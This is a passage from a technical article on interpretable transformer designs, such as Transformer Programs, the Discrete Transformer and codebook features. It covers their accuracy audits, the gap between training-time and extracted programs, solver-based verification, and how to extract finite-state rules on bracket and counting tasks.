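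Friedman, Wettig and Chen found the same steps in a program trained on two types of bracket. Its lookup table returns the value 13 when a closing bracket of the wrong type immediately follows an opening one, as in "(}", and a second-layer head passes the 13 on to later positions. This works partly like a dead state, but it detects only mismatches between adjacent brackets. In "(()}", the last bracket doesn't match the first, but the symbol just before it is ")", so another part of the program has to detect the error.

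Gradient descent can't directly adjust all-or-nothing choices, such as which variable a head reads, so during training the network uses a weighted mixture of the options. The weights are a softmax of (score + random noise)/τ, where τ is the temperature. Ignoring the noise, two options with scores of 1.0 and 0.6 get weights of 53% and 47% at the starting temperature of 3. At the final temperature of 0.01, the first option gets practically all the weight. After training, a converter keeps the highest-scoring option for each choice and writes the network out as Python.

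In 2023, the best programs labeled each position in a string of brackets "balanced", "valid so far" or "invalid". They were right at 99.30% of positions with one type of bracket and 99.09% with two, on inputs of up to 16 symbols including the start marker. But they were 9,975 and 5,406 lines long before simple pruning reduced them to 892 and 733.

For comparison, a ten-state machine correctly labels every string of up to 15 brackets of one type. Eight states record depths 0 to 7, and one is the dead state. The tenth is for strings that have reached depth 8, which have too few symbols left to become balanced.

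A program made of discrete parts can have many states. Position is one of its variables, so getting a state diagram still requires merging equivalent prefixes.

### Right labels and right strings

In October 2026, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke audited the method in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. For each of nine tasks, they trained 48 network configurations from five random starting points each, for a total of 2,160 models. They measured the share of correct labels and the share of inputs on which every label was correct. The table gives the best model for each task.

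| Task | Labels correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram (how often each symbol occurs) | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Brackets, one type (Dyck 1) | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Double histogram (how many symbols occur equally often) | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Brackets, two types (Dyck 2) | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
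| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

None of these nine models was right on every allowed input. Even the histogram and sorting programs, which had perfect test scores, failed on inputs that were not in the test samples.

In one of the Dyck 2 errors, the program labelled a prefix "invalid" after a mismatched bracket, then labelled the next prefix "valid so far", in effect leaving a dead state.

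The components can express a correct solution, since Lee and colleagues wrote six-layer programs by hand for both bracket tasks. But the best six-layer networks they trained got only 97.55% of whole strings right for Dyck 1 and 96.50% for Dyck 2.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen had found similar evidence that training is the limiting factor. They knew a correct two-layer program for reversing strings with up to 16 positions and 16 symbols, but training from random weights reached only about 24% accuracy. When they set the attention rules and the choice of input variables by hand and left the rest to training, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they also left the choice of input variables for one of the attention layers to training, no run exceeded 45%.

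*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) proposed changes to narrow the performance gap between these models and ordinary transformers. When Lee and colleagues implemented those changes for frequency ranking, average label accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. One implementation on one task doesn't settle whether the changes help elsewhere.

### The gap between the soft model and the program

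While the temperature is high, a head can pass on a blend of several variables, and later layers can learn to depend on that blend. The extracted program reads only one of the variables, so those layers receive inputs they were not trained on.

One addition network got 90.50% of whole answers right at epoch 71 of 500, while its choices were still soft. The program extracted from the same weights got 14.16%. The program was scored by a slightly different, more lenient rule, so scoring can't explain the drop. If the temperature followed the usual schedule, it was still about 1.3 at that point, far from the final 0.01.

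Finishing the run raised the same network's score, but only to 56.12%. On the double histogram task, all five networks trained on an improved mix of examples exceeded 99.89% at some point while soft, but their final scores were 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%. A high score during training is therefore a poor reason to trust the program, which has to be tested separately.

### Why one program failed on seven 4s

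The histogram task allows strings of one to seven symbols, drawn from the digits 0 to 5. On the string 4444444, the correct answer is 7 at every position, but the program with the perfect test score returned 6.

Its code showed that a numerical head had correctly counted seven 4s, but the classifier had labels only for 1 to 6. The converter takes these labels from the training data, which contained no example with seven equal symbols. Only six of the 335,922 possible strings have seven.

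Lee and colleagues then ran a second network, with the same configuration but a different random start, on all 335,922 strings. It failed on 42 of them: the six strings that repeat one symbol seven times, and 36 of the 216 strings in which some symbol occurs six times. The missing label explains only the first group, since the network had a label for 6. A uniform random sample of 2,000 strings would include none of the 42 failures about 78% of the time.

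To fix this, Lee and colleagues added many training strings in which one symbol was very frequent and retrained the whole network. All five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 strings. For this test, they ran the networks with all choices made discrete, rather than the exported Python.

When the input is seven 4s, the repaired program computes a count of 7 at each position, but from that count alone the classifier would output the label 6. Another head adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and this sum changes the output to 7. So a program can be correct on every allowed input without using the method a person would expect.

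The same kind of repair was much less reliable for sorting. Across about 30 retraining runs with six mixes of examples, only one network sorted every allowed string correctly.

### What a solver can prove

To search for failures, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that translates a trained program and the task's rules into logical constraints. A solver called Z3 then looks for an input of a given length that breaks the rules. There are three possible outcomes:

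- If the solver finds such an input, the researchers run the Python program on it to confirm that the answer is wrong.
- If it proves that no such input exists, the program is correct for that length and alphabet, provided the translation and the rules are right.
- If it runs out of time, nothing follows.

This is a bounded version of the equivalence query in L\*. A proof for strings of six symbols does not apply to strings of seven, and it covers only the rules that someone wrote down. For frequency ranking, the rules did not specify the order of equally frequent symbols, so even a proof would have left that order unchecked.

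The solver was also slow, taking about 100 minutes to check the double histogram program on strings of six symbols plus the start marker. It had not finished checking strings of seven symbols after eight hours, so the researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 of them and found no errors. Neither check covered strings of eight symbols, which were also in the program's training data.

At these sizes, running every input is often simpler than using a solver. There are only 32,768 strings of 15 symbols with one type of bracket, but about a billion with two types, which makes a solver that can rule out many strings at once more attractive.

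### The Discrete Transformer

A lookup table lists answers without giving the rule behind them. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer so that they could replace its parts with formulas. Its variables are ordinary numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small feed-forward network turns two numbers into one. As in Transformer Programs, training starts with mixtures of the options and lowers the temperature until each choice is nearly all-or-nothing.

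To extract the program, the researchers then use validation data to test whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each feed-forward network, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. They assemble the pieces by working backwards from the output, leaving out variables with very small weights. Some heads matched neither pattern, but in these tasks the final programs didn't need them.

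One task asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. After simplification, the extracted program was

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is exactly right for bits.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues compare their results with MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks from *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024). MIPS trains the smallest recurrent network it can find for a task, clusters the trained network's hidden vectors, and writes the network's one-step update as a lookup table. This gives a finite-state machine, and MIPS then searches for formulas that reproduce the table. In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, the vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that the recurrent networks had learnt perfectly.

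MIPS produced a perfect program for 21 of the 24 integer tasks in the comparison, and the Discrete Transformer did so for 20. Neither was perfect on balanced brackets, where the Discrete Transformer's program scored 0.98. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't represent. The comparison left out tasks whose rules don't fit the available formula operators, so it doesn't measure performance on the full MIPS benchmark.

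The Discrete Transformer scored 1.00 on Parity, which ordinary transformers rarely learn for long strings. But on tasks like this, the network outputs an answer after each symbol and can use its earlier answers, so it only needs to apply one transition at a time, like the transformers that write out their states in a chain of thought.

For example, the published program for a running total adds the last total to the number nine places back in the sequence. That number is the next input only because the sequence starts with exactly ten inputs, so with eleven inputs the program would add the wrong number.

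A formula can also be harder to read than a table. For a running total modulo 3, the published program adds the previous answer and the next input, then puts the sum through an expression with two fractions. For sums of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the result is close to the correct remainders, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. But the expression doesn't look like a remainder calculation, and a five-row table would be clearer.

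### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, impose a looser constraint on an existing transformer. They give each selected component a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. The network replaces each of the component's outputs with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. With k = 1 and 10,000 codes, the component can pass on at most 14 bits at each position. They then train the network further to work with this restriction.

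"Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers" tested its method on a machine with 100 states. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. It writes each state as two digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 180039. A four-layer transformer learnt to predict the next digit.

In the last three feed-forward layers, some codes were active only on the second digit of a particular state. These codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same recall.

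When the researchers replaced the feed-forward codes for one state with those for another, the network's prediction also shifted almost entirely towards the digits that could follow the new state. Replacing the codes in just one feed-forward layer, or only the attention codes, had much less effect.

This is good evidence that the codes affect the next prediction. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the last two digits of the input show the state, so the network never has to work it out from much earlier symbols, as it must for Parity or nested brackets. Codes that recorded only recent digits would pass the same tests. Such codes would be similar to the clusters of prefixes that track only the last symbol.

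The restriction also made the network worse at its task. The original transformer followed the machine's rules in 96.77% of its moves. With codebooks on the attention heads alone, it followed them in 96.39%. The network that Tamkin and colleagues analysed also had codebooks on the feed-forward layers, and it followed the rules in only 63.65% of its moves. Allowing 128 active codes at a time instead of one raised this to 95.82%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to interpret.

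### Accuracy, length and size

| Method | Accuracy | Input length | What there is to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | more than 50 points below ordinary transformers in the hardest setting | fixed maximum, at most 15 symbols in the audit's bracket tasks | hundreds or thousands of lines |
| Discrete Transformer | perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks | ten inputs in the main experiments | 22 to 124 lines in tests of different network sizes |
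| Codebook features | valid moves fell from 96.8% to 63.7% in the network analysed | 128 digits in the state-machine experiment | up to 10,000 codes per codebook, and no program |

The limit on length matters most for regular languages. A small DFA works on strings of any length. A Transformer Program's position variable has a separate value for each position, but only up to a maximum length, so the usual question of whether a model generalises to longer strings doesn't apply. The Discrete Transformer has no such variable, but it combines only a few numbers at a time, so tasks that depend on the whole string may need more layers as strings get longer.

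Lookup tables also grow quickly. If each variable can take 16 values, a table with two inputs has 256 rows. Lee and colleagues' handwritten program for frequency ranking uses a single large table, whose size grows roughly as N^V for strings of length N over V symbols. With six symbols, doubling the length makes the table about 64 times larger. Their addition program avoids such a table by passing carries from layer to layer, but it needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers.

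A program may be hard to understand as a whole even when every line is readable. The frequency-ranking programs in the audit had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace why a program gave a particular wrong answer, but they didn't recover its overall method.

### Why this reveals little about ordinary transformers

Friedman, Wettig and Chen say they aim to design a more readable transformer, not to extract rules from an existing one. Its components differ from the usual ones in ways that affect which algorithms are easy to learn. For example, a numerical head adds up values, while an ordinary attention head averages them, so a numerical head that counts 0s would avoid the errors that ordinary one-layer networks make when a long run of 1s follows a single 0.

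Zhang, Bi and colleagues showed that the components available to a network affect which algorithm it learns. Their network normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic in a feed-forward layer. When they removed the feed-forward layers, it learnt to do this with an attention head that copies the larger number. Both methods are correct, and we can't tell from either which one an ordinary transformer would use.

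Codebook training starts with an ordinary transformer but changes it. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the attention codebooks, only 58.48% of the model's moves were valid, compared with 96.39% when the network could adapt. The codes therefore describe the adapted network, whose computation may have changed to fit them.

A program from one of these models can still serve as a hypothesis about an ordinary transformer trained on the same task. To test it, one would compare the two on the same strings and intervene on the ordinary transformer's components. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompile their programs from those components, so they can offer the programs as direct evidence about ordinary transformers, even though the programs match them only approximately. A program can match a fully discrete model exactly, but that helps only someone willing to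 use the discrete model in place of the ordinary one.
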